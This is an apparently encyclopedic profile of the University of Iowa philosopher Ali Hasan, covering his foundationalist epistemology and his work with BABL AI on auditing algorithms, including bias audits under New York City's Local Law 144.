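# Ali Hasan: from epistemology at the University of Iowa to algorithm auditing at BABL AI

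## Philosophical career and work on justified belief, 2008 to the present

Ali Hasan is a philosopher at the University of Iowa who works mainly in epistemology, the study of knowledge and of what makes a belief reasonable to hold. Hasan defends the old-fashioned view that all justified beliefs ultimately rest on things we are directly aware of, such as our own pains. More recently, Hasan has also worked on artificial intelligence, helping the Iowa City firm BABL AI develop methods for auditing algorithms and arguing that people credit chatbots with an understanding that the chatbots probably lack.

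Hasan received a doctorate from the University of Washington in 2008. PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, lists the dissertation as "Skepticism and the Foundations of Empirical Justification", and much of Hasan's later work is on the same subject. Hasan now chairs the philosophy department at Iowa. The University of Iowa's *Ali Hasan, PhD* page gives the title as DEO, or departmental executive officer, Iowa's term for a department head. Hasan is also affiliated faculty at the law school, whose profile page, the University of Iowa's *Ali Hasan*, lists ethics, philosophy of mind, the history of modern philosophy and philosophy of religion as further interests. Hasan's wider publications include a chapter on how the medieval philosophers al-Ghazali and Ibn Rushd disagreed about God and creation, and a co-written article on how dancers who improvise together can act as a group without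 a detailed plan.

### The regress problem

In *The Structure of Justification*, a handbook chapter from 2025, Hasan uses the example of a closed bank to introduce the regress problem. Suppose you believe that your bank is closed today because it is Sunday and the bank always closes on Sundays. You believe that it is Sunday because your phone shows the date, and you trust the phone because you remember it being right before. Each reason is another belief, which can be questioned in the same way. The problem concerns epistemic justification, meaning whatever makes a belief reasonable from the standpoint of truth. If believing that the bank is open would cheer you up, that may be a reason of some sort to believe it, but it is not evidence about the bank.

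The chain of reasons can end in a belief that nothing justifies, go on forever, circle back to where it started, or end in a belief that is justified without depending on any other belief. Philosophers call this last kind of belief basic or foundational. Foundationalists hold that every justified belief is either basic or rests ultimately on basic ones, and they have traditionally argued for this by ruling out the other three options.

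Hardly anyone defends the view that a chain of justification ends in an unjustified belief. Hasan calls this view "garbage foundationalism" and imagines someone over six feet tall who believes that aliens have abducted every human over that height, and who therefore concludes that they have been abducted too. The inference is valid, but the conclusion is unjustified if the belief about tall people is unjustified. A theory that counted the conclusion as justified would justify any fantasy.

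Infinitists, of whom Peter Klein is the best known, accept the endless chain of reasons. The obvious objection is that nobody has infinitely many beliefs. An infinitist can answer that the reasons need only be available. You had probably never considered whether bananas are carburetors, yet you were ready to deny it as soon as it came up, and there may be no limit to the things you would agree to in that way. Hasan doesn't contest this answer. He objects instead that an unsupported belief gives no reason to think anything true, and that putting another belief behind it, or infinitely many, doesn't supply one. Klein has replied that justification emerges from the series as a whole rather than traveling along the chain. Hasan answers that having an endless supply of supporting propositions available doesn't make the supported one any more likely to be true.

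Coherentists reject the picture of justification as a chain. They hold that beliefs support one another, and that each is justified by belonging to a coherent web. The beliefs that the streets are wet, that the forecast called for rain and that you heard thunder earlier are related in this way. Coherence requires more than consistency, since 5 + 7 = 12 is consistent with apples growing on trees, but it doesn't require beliefs to entail one another. Hasan again worries about truth, because a perfectly coherent web of beliefs could have no connection to the world, or even to the believer's own experience.

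Hasan takes seriously a reply based on a brain in a vat that has exactly your beliefs and experiences. Its beliefs about its surroundings are false, yet they seem just as reasonable as yours. So perhaps a justified belief need only be likely to be true from the believer's own point of view, and infinitists and coherentists could try to secure that by also requiring people to believe that their beliefs are reliable. Hasan objects that this extra belief would need an extra belief of its own, and so on, until the requirement called for beliefs too complex for children, and arguably adults, to form. He also objects that adding another belief doesn't answer anyone who doubted that beliefs alone could provide justification.

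Even if that is right, ruling out the rivals doesn't show that basic beliefs exist. The philosopher James Pryor has pointed out that an argument by elimination works only if it rules out every alternative, and a skeptic could accept every step and still conclude that nobody is justified in believing anything. Pryor prefers to argue from examples. If you have a headache, you are justified in believing that you have one, and it is hard to say what other belief you would be inferring it from. Hasan suggests that foundationalists use the examples to show that some beliefs are basic and the regress argument to show that the rest depend on them.

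The examples also show that the word "basic" has to be used carefully. Your belief that you believe you are sitting down arguably depends on your belief that you are sitting down, but not on that belief being justified. Hasan distinguishes three senses of "foundational belief" and doubts that any single definition captures what foundationalists and their opponents disagree about.

Foundationalists still have to explain what justifies a basic belief. If merely having the belief were enough, any belief would be justified. Reliabilists such as Alvin Goldman hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually yields true beliefs, whether or not the believer knows anything about the process. This ties justification to truth, but it also means that your beliefs could go from justified to unjustified and back without your noticing any change. Access internalists reject this consequence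 and hold that a belief is justified only if the believer is aware of, or has access to, some reason to think it true. Hasan agrees with them (his 2020 chapter is titled "The Grounds of Knowledge Must Be Accessible"), so he needs a kind of foundation that a person can be aware of without relying on another belief.

### Being aware of a pain

The account Hasan defends comes from Richard Fumerton, a philosopher at the same university. The two co-wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Foundationalist Theories of Epistemic Justification*. Fumerton wrote the 2005 version alone, but a bibliography at Philosophie.ch lists both men for the winter 2016 edition. It also lists both for the spring 2014 edition of a companion entry on knowledge by acquaintance, which was revised in 2019. The entry on foundationalism was revised in 2022, according to the same bibliography.

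Acquaintance, a term that goes back to Bertrand Russell, is direct awareness of something. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge by Acquaintance and Knowledge by Description* contrasts knowing your own pain at first hand with knowing your brain's chemistry only at second hand. Someone with a headache who gets caught up in a conversation may lose awareness of the pain for a while, even though the pain seems to have been there all along. Acquaintance also differs from belief, because you can believe something false but can't be acquainted with a headache that doesn't exist.

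Suppose, then, that you have a headache and believe that you have one. On Fumerton's account the belief is justified, with no help from other beliefs, if three things hold together:

1. You are acquainted with the headache.
2. You are acquainted with your thought that you have a headache.
3. You are acquainted with the correspondence between them, that is, with the thought's fitting the fact.

The last condition is the unusual one, and Hasan and Fumerton's encyclopedia entry motivates it with an example about color. You might see a very specific shade of fuchsia and correctly believe that it is fuchsia, yet be so bad at telling shades apart that you were only guessing. You would lack any awareness that the thought fits what you see. Fumerton argues that once you have that awareness too, everything that makes the thought true is before your mind, and justification requires nothing more.

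Fumerton loosens the conditions slightly to allow for error. You might mistake an itch for a mild pain and still be justified in your belief, because you are acquainted with something very similar to mild pain. Several critics doubt that an acquaintance theorist can consistently allow this, and Hasan and Fumerton have both written replies.

### The Sellarsian dilemma

The best-known objection to views of this kind goes back to Wilfrid Sellars, and philosophers usually discuss it in the form Laurence BonJour gave it. If direct awareness of a headache already involves a judgment, or at least the use of a concept such as "pain", the judgment needs a justification too and the regress returns. If it doesn't, the awareness is just something that happens in the mind, and it is hard to see how it could be a reason to believe anything. Donald Davidson also made this second point, arguing that sensations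 cause beliefs but that causing a belief doesn't justify it.

In *Internalist Foundationalism and the Sellarsian Dilemma*, Hasan (2013) first qualifies Davidson's point. He argues that an experience can support a belief as well as cause it, because a belief can describe an experience accurately, and accurate description is neither a causal relation nor an inference. But for an internalist, accuracy alone doesn't justify a belief. A person may correctly believe that there is a red pentagon somewhere in a visual field crowded with colors and shapes, and even be attending to it, without being justified. Justification also requires some grasp of the fit between the belief and the experience.

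BonJour, who had by then become a foundationalist, saw this and required that people be able to recognize that the belief fits the experience. Hasan objects that BonJour treats this recognition as a further judgment. If that judgment needs another judgment of fit to support it, the regress starts again, and if it doesn't, it is unclear why the original belief needed one. Fumerton avoids this problem because acquaintance with the fit is not a judgment and needs no justification. Because the person is also acquainted with the thought itself, this awareness bears on whether the thought is true.

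Hasan rejects one of Fumerton's objections to BonJour. BonJour holds that awareness is built into every conscious experience, and Fumerton had objected that this would make each experience infinitely complex, with an awareness of the awareness and so on. Hasan thinks that the awareness built into a pain, for example, is awareness of the pain, and that it does not require a further awareness of itself. Fumerton himself treats acquaintance as a relation between a self and something else, which has the awkward consequence that being aware of your awareness seems to require being aware of a self. Hasan leaves open which view is right.

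The larger difficulty is that many people look inward and find no acquaintance with correspondence, the fit between a thought and a fact. Hasan replies that checking for this acquaintance is far harder than having it. To verify that you have it, you would have to be acquainted with the acquaintance itself, with the thought that you have it, and with the fit between those two, so it is no surprise if people fail to find it. This defends the view by explaining how people could miss the acquaintance if it exists, but it gives a doubter little reason to think that it does.

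### Bergmann's dilemma

Michael Bergmann's dilemma, from a 2006 book, applies more broadly, to internalism as a whole. Internalists usually support their view with BonJour's example of Norman, a perfectly reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence for or against having such a power. One day Norman comes to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. Most internalists say that Norman isn't justified, because from his own perspective the belief is no better than a hunch.

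They conclude that Norman must be aware of something that supports the belief. Bergmann asks what sort of awareness this is. If it involves thinking of the supporting item as relevant to the belief's truth, that thought must be justified too, which requires awareness of something else and a more complicated thought about it, and so on without end. If it doesn't, a person could have this awareness and be no better off than Norman.

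In *Classical Foundationalism and Bergmann’s Dilemma for Internalism*, Hasan (2011) disputes the second half of the dilemma but not the first. In the headache example, he argues, if you are directly aware of the pain, of your thought that you have it, and of the match between them, you don't also need to classify the pain as relevant to the thought. This is because, from your perspective, it is already no accident that the belief is true.

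Bergmann had anticipated something like this with the case of Jack, who has an experience of red, believes that he has it, and is aware that the belief matches the experience, but regards the experience as no more relevant to the belief than a mild pain in his left knee. Hasan distinguishes two versions of the case. If Jack merely has no opinion about relevance, his awareness of the match is enough to justify the belief. If he positively believes that the experience is irrelevant, perhaps because a philosophically trained prankster has misled him, that belief may cancel his justification or may be too poorly supported to do so. Either way, it doesn't follow that the awareness contributed nothing, since evidence can still count for something when later evidence outweighs it. Hasan also suspects that Norman is a misleading example to generalize from. Norman's belief about the President's whereabouts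 is cut off from everything else he knows and does seem to need support from some further belief, but a belief about one's own headache may not need such support.

The reply is limited, since Hasan concedes that awareness of a visual experience of a white ball does not by itself justify believing that a ball is there. That would also take some grasp of how experiences bear on objects, and Fumerton admits that he cannot believe we are directly acquainted with relations of probability. Hasan does not need to solve this problem to answer Bergmann, who was willing to let internalists be skeptics about the external world as long as they could justify some beliefs.

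### The speckled hen

Another puzzle is harder to answer. If you glance at a hen with 48 speckles on the side facing you, all 48 may appear in your visual experience, so you seem to be directly aware of a pattern of 48 speckles. Yet you aren't justified in believing that there are 48 unless you count them. If the hen had three speckles, you would be justified in believing that there were three without counting. Acquaintance with the pattern can't explain the difference, because you have it in both cases.

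Fumerton's third condition gives the acquaintance theorist a reply. You are aware that the thought "three" fits when you see three speckles, but not that "forty-eight" fits when you see 48. Hasan's red pentagon example illustrates the same point. But the theorist then has to explain why you are aware of the fit in only one case. If the explanation is simply that people are good at recognizing threes and bad at recognizing forty-eights, justification seems to depend on a reliable ability, and Goldman thought reliability was what mattered.

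### Michael Huemer and how things seem

Michael Huemer's phenomenal conservatism requires much less for justification. Huemer holds that if something seems true to you and you have no reason to doubt it, you have at least some justification for believing it. A seeming is not a belief, since the two lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal after you learn that they are the same length. On this view, many everyday beliefs are easily justified, such as that there is a cat on your lap or that you had fish for dinner last night. Huemer asks how anyone who rejects the view will avoid skepticism about the external world, the past and values.

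Hasan objects that a seeming, taken by itself, doesn't improve your view of the truth. Suppose it seems to you that there is a red table in the room. Once you notice this, it may count as evidence for a red table, but a white table under red lights or a hallucination would look the same. You need a reason to think the table is really there and red, and the seeming doesn't provide one. Likewise, if we add to Norman's story that it seems true to him that the President is in New York, he is no better placed than before. Other critics point to seemings with bad origins. If Jack looks angry to Jill partly because she is afraid he is angry with her, it is odd to say that this gives her a reason to believe he is.

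Some phenomenal conservatives reply that Jill's case isn't troubling as long as she is unaware of her fear's influence. In *Phenomenal Conservatism and Bergmann’s Dilemma*, Moretti and Piazza argue that Huemer's view also escapes the dilemma. Huemer has also charged that the position of the view's critics is self-defeating because it can't be both true and justified. In *Phenomenal conservatism, classical foundationalism, and internalist justification*, another paper from 2013, Hasan argues that this charge fails.

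The choice between Huemer's and Hasan's views depends largely on which drawback a person would rather accept. Huemer makes justification easy to get, perhaps too easy. Hasan's foundations are firmer, but there may be very few of them, limited to present experiences and some simple necessary truths. In the 2025 chapter, Hasan admits that views based on direct awareness have trouble avoiding radical skepticism while also giving a plausible picture of the mind. Hasan continues the argument with appearance-based theories in *A Critique of Phenomenal Explanationism* (2026), published online in June, which criticizes Kevin McCain's version. Hasan objects, among other things, that McCain overintellectualizes ordinary perception and leaves room for skepticism about memory.

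### From experience to the world

If we are directly aware only of experience, we need inference to justify beliefs about tables and hens. Hasan relies on inference to the best explanation, the principle that a hypothesis which explains the total evidence better is more probable. A 2017 chapter defends the view that this kind of reasoning is justified a priori, or independently of experience, against the objection that no interpretation of probability is compatible with that view. Hasan (2018), in *Skepticism and Spatial Objects*, assumes the principle and applies it to the shapes in our visual experience. Three lines that meet in a Y could come from the corner of a box or from three separate sticks that happen to line up. When the viewer steps to the side, the lines from the corner still meet, but the lines from the sticks separate. A single view settles very little, but a long series of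 views fits what solid objects would project by ordinary geometry, and Hasan argues that such objects explain the series better than the traditional skeptical hypotheses do. Hasan acknowledges that this result is modest, since a hypothesis can be more probable than each of its rivals and still be less probable than all of them put together. The argument also depends on memory of earlier views, and in a 2021 paper Hasan argues that we can justify trusting memory by its explanatory power, without relying on memory in the process.

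Hasan has also worked on Pascal's Mugging, a puzzle about rational choice in which an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises a reward so large that handing over the wallet seems the better bet even if the chance of getting the reward is tiny. *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, a dialogue he wrote with Avram Hiller of Portland State University (Hiller and Hasan 2023, in print 2025), proposes a "many muggers" reply. For all Pascal can tell, some other being is just as likely to give the same reward to a person who keeps the wallet, so the remote chances cancel out and Pascal can ignore them without giving up classical decision theory.

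## The move into algorithm auditing with BABL AI, 2018 to 2022

Hasan's work on algorithms began around 2018, when he and two colleagues at Iowa, Shea Brown and Jovana Davidovic, faced the prospect of auditing one and couldn't find a method. Brown (2021), in *Algorithm Auditing Framework*, recalls that there were plenty of principles and proposals, but nothing the three could put into practice without improvising. So they devised their own framework and tried it out for about three years before publishing it.

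Brown is an astrophysicist who taught in Iowa's physics and astronomy department. Brown started BABL AI in 2018 as a side job and, after almost 12 years of teaching at the university, gave notice to run the firm full time, as Ehsan and Brown discuss on their podcast about irresponsible uses of AI. Davidovic is a philosopher who works mainly on the ethics of war and co-leads a project on AI-enabled weapons at PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo. BABL AI's *About Us* page lists Davidovic as co-founder and chief ethics officer.

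BABL AI called Hasan a senior advisor in August 2024, and its team page still did in August 2026. Two other senior advisors, Benjamin Lange and Mitt Regan, later wrote with the original three. Lange leads a research group on the ethics of AI in Munich and was previously a visiting researcher with Google's AI ethics team, according to LMU Munich's *Dr. Benjamin Lange*.

### The 2021 framework

Brown, Davidovic and Hasan published the framework in January 2021 in *The algorithm audit*. They objected that existing proposals were either too general to follow or dealt only with technical notions such as statistical fairness. They defined an ethical audit as an assessment of the harm an algorithm does to people's rights and interests, which also identifies the features or situations that cause the harm. They used "algorithm" to mean a whole socio-technical system, including the mathematics inside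 the software and the people, organization and procedures involved in using it.

The auditor first determines the audit's purpose. A regulator may want to know whether a bank's lending software meets a legal standard. The company selling the software may want to find risks to its reputation, and members of the public may want to decide whether to deal with the bank.

The auditor then describes the context, which Brown and colleagues think earlier proposals neglected. The same software may do little harm if a loan officer treats its risk score as one consideration among several, but a great deal if the officer rejects everyone below a certain score. If a property company's software automatically rejects every applicant who scores below some cutoff, the auditor should find out how the company chose the cutoff and test whether moving it slightly would affect richer and poorer applicants differently.

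After establishing the context, the auditor lists the stakeholders, meaning everyone whose interests or rights the algorithm could affect. For software that grades essays in an English class, these include the students, their parents and teachers, the school, the vendor, the regulator and society at large. A category like "students" is often too broad, because the same software can affect people in it very differently. Students of color may face a risk from essay-grading software that other students don't face, and a digital passport system may cause particular trouble for travelers who wear a hijab.

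Next, the auditor scores the algorithm on metrics, which are features that could matter ethically. Brown and colleagues list 13 in five categories.

| Category | Metrics | A question the auditor might ask |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Societal bias; statistical bias | Do some social groups get systematically lower scores? |
| Effectiveness | Accuracy; stability and repeatability; efficiency of data use | Does the same input give the same output a month later? |
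| Transparency | Transparency of architecture; explainability; transparency of use; transparency of data use and collection | Do people know what data the company collects about them? |
| Direct impacts | Potential for misuse and abuse; infringement of legal rights | Could someone use the software to violate people's rights? |
| Security and access | Security of and access to the algorithm; security of and access to the data | Who outside the organization can use it? |

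Statistical and societal bias can overlap. Statistical bias is a gap between an algorithm's estimate and the true value, as when software gives everyone too low a credit score. Societal bias reflects an existing social inequality. Smartphone data, for example, overrepresent people who can afford smartphones, so an algorithm that relies on the data may favor what those people want.

The auditor should score each metric without considering whom a bad score would hurt. Brown (2021) explains in *The Algorithm Audit*, a summary on the journal's blog, that separating the description of the software from the judgment about people's interests forces the auditor to think about each stakeholder explicitly. It also lets different teams do the two jobs and lets an auditor reuse part of the analysis when the same software is used elsewhere. The separation doesn't work for every metric, since nobody can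 tell whether an algorithm infringes people's rights without considering what rights they have. Brown and colleagues admit that the "direct impacts" category doesn't fit neatly, but they keep it because it covers some of the worst uses of algorithms.

### The relevancy matrix

The last part of the framework, the relevancy matrix, connects the metrics to the interests. For each pairing, the auditor asks how much a poor score on the metric would threaten the interest. Brown and colleagues illustrate this with the essay-grading software, using two of a student's interests (privacy and non-discrimination) and two metrics (societal bias and transparency of data use and collection).

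Societal bias has low relevance to privacy and high relevance to non-discrimination, because bias against poorer students would be unfair but wouldn't reveal anything private about them. Whether students know about and consent to what happens to their data is highly relevant to privacy. It has medium relevance to non-discrimination, because the vendor might use the data to update the software, which could compound any bias. An auditor who learned that the vendor never did this would presumably lower the non-discrimination rating.

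The software's performance is scored separately from these relevance ratings. Suppose testing shows that the software is biased against poorer students, but the school clearly explains what happens to their data. The software then gets a low score for societal bias, meaning it does badly, and a high score for transparency. These two scores are hypothetical, but the relevance ratings come from the paper.

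| Student's interest | Societal bias (invented score: low) | Transparency of data use and collection (invented score: high) |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Low relevance | High relevance |
| Non-discrimination | High relevance: raises a flag | Medium relevance |

Each cell gives the metric score followed by its relevance to the interest. A (low, high) pair is a concern because the software does badly on something that matters a lot to that interest. Here it occurs only for non-discrimination and societal bias. The same low bias score is not a concern for privacy, where the pair is (low, low).

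If you swap the invented scores, so that the software is fair but the school tells students nothing about their data, the flag moves to privacy. Non-discrimination then gets the pair (low, medium), and whether that counts against the software depends on who wants the audit. A regulator may only need to look for (low, high) pairs among the interests it has authority to protect. A company managing its risks needs a detailed explanation of every such pair. Someone making a general ethical judgment may object to a poor score on almost any metric relevant to the interests they care about.

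The main weakness of the method is that "low" and "high" have no fixed meaning. Two auditors could find the same gap between the grades of richer and poorer students and disagree about whether it deserves a low score. Brown and colleagues say that all such ratings need standardized rubrics, but they don't supply any. This is a serious omission by their own standards, because they think a genuine audit has to be consistent and repeatable. They also give no rule for combining the pairs into an overall verdict. They describe the framework as a sketch that needs more work before anyone can fully implement it. The matrix is probably best understood as a way to make an auditor's judgments explicit, so that other people can see where they disagree.

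### Audits, assurances and assessments

By 2022 the team had spent four years advising clients in several industries. *Algorithmic Bias and Risk Assessments*, by Hasan, Brown and colleagues, uses hypothetical examples because confidentiality agreements kept the team from discussing real cases, but the central features of the examples come from assessments they had done. Readers can follow the reasoning but can't check how often the method found a serious harm or whether clients fixed it.

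The team had also become stricter about the word "audit". They now used it roughly as accountants do, following a taxonomy that Brown had co-written. In an audit, an independent party checks an organization's algorithm against transparent rules or laws, on behalf of the public or another outsider, and finds that it either complies or doesn't. An assurance is also independent, but it can end in a grade or a written evaluation, and it can apply standards that aren't legally binding, such as the OECD's principles for AI. An assessment is a service to the organization itself, which can use its own staff or hire a firm, and it usually ends in recommendations. By these definitions, a company that used the 2021 framework to manage its own risks would be getting an assessment.

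An assessor can work closely with the client, tailor the evaluation to the product and suggest improvements, including ones that no law requires, whereas an auditor has to apply criteria set in advance and can't advise the client. But Hasan and his colleagues acknowledge that an assessment doesn't give outsiders the same assurance of independence, even if the client publishes the report. In 2022 they thought assessments were still the main way to examine how algorithms affect people, because there were few laws for auditors to apply, and they expected assessments to stay important once such laws arrived.

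### Finding the harms and ranking them

The team's ethical risk assessments have two stages. In the first, the assessors try to identify every harm the algorithm could plausibly cause. They don't yet ask how serious or likely each harm is, which makes them less likely to overlook one because it seemed minor at first. They read academic research on similar technology and news reports about people's experiences with it, and they talk to customers, designers, developers and support staff. The greatest risks usually fall on the people the algorithm is used on, such as job applicants or passengers in self-driving cars, but assessors shouldn't assume this at the outset.

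The assessors need the second stage because they don't have time to study every possible harm in depth. They trace each risk to the product feature that mainly causes it and ask whether the product needs that feature. If it doesn't, the client may be able to remove the risk easily. They then estimate how severe and how likely each harm is, and multiply the two to get an expected risk. They make the same calculation for the closest alternative that doesn't use AI, since an algorithm that makes mistakes may still do better than the people it replaces.

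Hasan and colleagues use self-driving cars to show why the total isn't enough. Suppose, to invent some figures, that human drivers in a city hit 10 pedestrians a year, two of them in one poor neighborhood, and that self-driving cars would hit only four, all in that neighborhood. The total would fall by more than half, but the number in that neighborhood would double. Hasan and colleagues say that if self-driving cars' harm falls more disproportionately on people of color or particular neighborhoods than the harm from ordinary cars does, assessors should count it as significant even when the overall risk is lower. This seems right, but it means that multiplication alone can't determine the ranking. Hasan and colleagues also give no scale for comparing, for example, an injury with a loss of privacy, so the ranking still depends heavily on the assessors' judgment.

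In a later conversation with Ehsan, Brown described how BABL AI would have handled a case that was not its own. The US Federal Trade Commission had barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its stores for five years. Rite Aid's system flagged shoppers who seemed to match people on a list of suspects, and employees might then follow them around the store. Brown said that BABL AI would have started by asking which employees received the alerts, how the company had trained them, and whether they understood the system's limits. It would then have tested for the errors that such systems are known to make with women and people with darker skin. If the bias proved impossible to remove, the firm would have asked whether the system was still worth using. Brown guessed that Rite Aid would have received a lighter penalty had it gone through this process, but conceded that he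 hadn't read the full documentation.

### Testing software that screens résumés

Companies often ask assessors only for a bias test. Hasan and colleagues argue that the ethical risk assessment has to come first, because a team can't test for everything and needs a basis for choosing what to test for. Their main example is software that reads résumés and ranks the applicants.

Knowing what the job requires and who applies helps the assessors judge which details in a résumé are fair signs of ability and which groups to compare. They should also look for proxies, which are details that stand in for race, gender or class without naming them. For instance, the software might have learned to favor certain schools or hobbies without anyone intending it. One way to check is to compare how the software ranks applications that are identical except for the applicant's race or gender.

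The risk assessment also guides the choice of what to measure. A false negative is a good applicant whom the software ranks low, and a false positive is a weak applicant whom it ranks high. False negatives are unfair to the people turned away, while false positives are especially worrying in fields like medicine, where a bad hire can do great damage. The assessors also have to compare these error rates across groups. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 100 qualified men and 100 qualified women apply, and the software turns away 10 of the men and 30 of the women. The overall false-negative rate of 20% doesn't show that the rate is three times as high for women as for men.

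Suitable data for such a test is hard to get. Ideally, the assessors would use many real résumés from people likely to apply for such jobs, labeled with self-reported race and gender. Small companies rarely have these, so the assessors may have to write artificial résumés to test for the failures they consider most dangerous. They also need an independent way to judge which applicants are good, so they can tell when the software is wrong. If they relied on the past decisions of biased managers, they would build the bias into the test.

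The assessors then return to the risk assessment with the results of the bias test, because they can't finish ranking the harms until they know how the software performs. They can also compare the results with what applicants say. Sometimes people distrust an algorithm mainly because nobody has explained it to them, and a clear explanation might then help where a better algorithm wouldn't.

An assessor who is free to revise the test could, even unintentionally, revise it in the client's favor. The team therefore agrees on the scope with the client after the initial risk assessment and doesn't change it afterward. Hasan and colleagues recommend that different people choose the test data and run the test, since adding or removing a few résumés can change the result when the data set is small. Their own team was too small for this, so they fixed the data before testing and adopted a rule that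 they couldn't change it later without deliberating again and recording that they had done so. This precaution is sensible, but it depends on the team following its own rule.

### What people should be able to know about an algorithm

In the team's experience, misunderstanding was a major source of harm. People who don't know how a system works may avoid a product that would help them, and employees who don't know may misread its output. Hasan and colleagues recommend more transparency, and distinguish four kinds, which also appear among the metrics in the 2021 framework:

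- Transparency of architecture is the availability of knowledge about the algorithm itself, such as its code, its inputs and outputs, and whether it is a neural network.
- Explainability is the ability to say why the algorithm produced a particular output, such as a low ranking for one applicant.
- Transparency of use means that people know an algorithm is being used and for what purpose.
- Transparency of data use and collection means that people know what data the organization collects, how long it keeps them and why.

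Developers and organizations that deploy an algorithm mostly need the first two, while the people it affects mostly need the other two. An applicant gains little from seeing a neural network's weights, and publishing them could expose a company's trade secrets or help people game the system. People often ignore or misread even simple disclosures. Hasan and colleagues therefore recommend clear communication at the points where misunderstandings tend to arise, and sometimes a short training session before people can use the product. They also want organizations to make a specific officer or committee responsible for AI ethics. They warn that the assessment may achieve nothing unless the client is seriously committed.

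Explainability is the hardest of the four to achieve. For some algorithms, even experts can give only a partial or approximate explanation of a particular output. Hasan and colleagues suggest that using such an algorithm could arguably still be justified in some contexts, such as diagnosing a disease, if someone has verified that it is highly reliable. They note that explanations may still be necessary for other reasons, such as working out who is responsible when something goes wrong. They advise organizations to err on the side of more explainability, at least for the experts who build and run the systems, and to look carefully at any reliance on a system that even the experts can't explain.

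The argument relies heavily on testing, which can be difficult. To verify that software diagnoses a disease reliably, testers need an independent way of knowing which patients have it. To check that it works equally well for patients of different races, they also need accurate information about race, and collecting that information creates privacy risks. Verifying an algorithm that ranks job applicants may be even harder, because people can reasonably disagree about who the best applicant was.

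## Audits under New York City's hiring law, 2022 to the present

In 2021 New York City passed Local Law 144, which requires employers to get a bias audit of certain software they use in hiring and promotion. The law took effect in July 2023. BABL AI began auditing software under it in 2022, and Hasan and five colleagues published the firm's method in 2024.

### What the law requires

The law applies to tools that score, classify or recommend candidates and that "substantially assist or replace" an employer's judgment. A tool meets this test if the employer relies only on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a different conclusion, according to *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the law firm DLA Piper's advice to employers. The original proposal aimed to cover most such tools, according to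 PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*, a trade-press account of a study of the law. Under the final version, employers largely decide whether the law applies to them.

An employer that uses such a tool must have had an independent auditor examine it within the past year. It must also post a summary of the results on its website and notify candidates that it uses the tool. The fine can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

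The audit must report how often the tool selects people of each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. US regulators use a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, under which a ratio below 0.8 is evidence of adverse impact. A hiring practice has an adverse impact if it puts a group at a disadvantage, whether or not anyone intended it.

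However, a tool doesn't have to pass its audit. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, point out that the law sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer could use a tool that selected women half as often as men and still comply with Local Law 144, if it got the audit, posted the summary and notified candidates. The employer might still be breaking separate laws against discrimination. Local Law 144 also doesn't require the auditor to look at age, disability or pregnancy.

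Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules don't specify whether the auditor examines the software alone or the whole hiring decision, how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, or what evidence to collect. BABL AI had to answer these questions itself before it could sell an audit.

### The criterion audit

The firm's answer is the criterion audit, an independent check of whether a system complies with a law or standard. This is the strict sense of "audit" that the team had adopted by 2022. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) models the criterion audit on financial auditing. Khoa Lam of BABL AI and Borhane Blili-Hamelin, who also belonged to the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, wrote the paper with Lange, Davidovic, Brown and Hasan. The auditor works from a list of criteria, all of which the system must satisfy.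 Each criterion is specific enough that evidence can show whether the system satisfies it.

A criterion audit has four main features. The criteria are standardized and public, so readers know what the auditor checked. The audit measures compliance with something specific, such as a law. The auditors have standardized training and accreditation, as accountants do. The public can see at least part of the results.

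Lam and his colleagues count an auditor as independent if it has no contract with the company, or if the company pays for the audit but there are rigorous safeguards against conflicts of interest. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, instead call any auditor with a contract "internal", so by their definition an audit that a company hires BABL AI to do is internal. Each arrangement has a drawback. Auditors without a contract usually struggle to get the information they need, while those with one can be chosen and paid by the company they audit.

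An auditor can assess the software directly or verify tests run by the company. BABL AI designed its New York criteria for the second approach, indirect verification. Lam and colleagues argue that this is more efficient for companies that already have staff to do the testing, and that auditors who ran the tests themselves might not judge their own work impartially. They concede that direct assessment may guard better against rubber-stamping. Indirect verification also lets the company make the initial choice of data and metrics, so the audit depends heavily on how hard the auditor questions those choices.

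The audit has five steps:

1. The auditor learns how the software works and how people use it, through a questionnaire or interviews.
2. The company submits documents as evidence for each criterion. The auditor asks for more if necessary and forms an initial opinion.
3. The auditor checks that the evidence is truthful, for instance by examining communication logs or watching the company repeat a calculation, and reaches a final opinion.
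4. The auditor publishes a report on whether the system met each criterion, with an overall outcome and a formal opinion. The company may first check it for factual errors.
5. The system receives a certificate that shows whether it passed.

The team wrote 14 criteria for audits under Local Law 144. Eight concern disparate impact (also called adverse impact), the only thing the law explicitly requires an audit to assess. The company must justify the decisions behind its figures, such as which data it used and whether "selected" means a candidate got an interview or a job. It must also disclose which settings its customers can change and whether these affect who gets selected.

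Three criteria concern governance. The company must have a person, or preferably a committee, who is accountable for the risk of bias, can influence changes to the product, and was already doing the job before the audit began. The other three require the company to have done a risk assessment much like the team's own from 2022. The law mentions neither governance nor risk assessment, but Lam and colleagues include them because they think an auditor can't tell whether the figures are reliable without knowing how the company manages bias and decides what to test.

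### What an impact ratio can show

Suppose, to invent an example, that a tool selects 80 of 200 men and 45 of 150 women. The selection rates are 0.40 and 0.30, so the impact ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75, which is below the four-fifths guideline. But chance alone can produce a gap between two groups, especially small ones. The usual check is a z-test, which compares the gap with the variation you would expect if the tool really selected men and women at the same rate. Here the tool selects 125 of 350 people overall, a rate of 0.357, which gives

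z = (0.40 − 0.30) / √(0.357 × 0.643 × (1/200 + 1/150)) ≈ 1.93

A difference is significant at the 5% level if z is at least 1.96, so this one falls slightly short. With twice as many applicants and the same selection rates, z would be about 2.73 and the difference would be clearly significant, but the impact ratio would still be 0.75.

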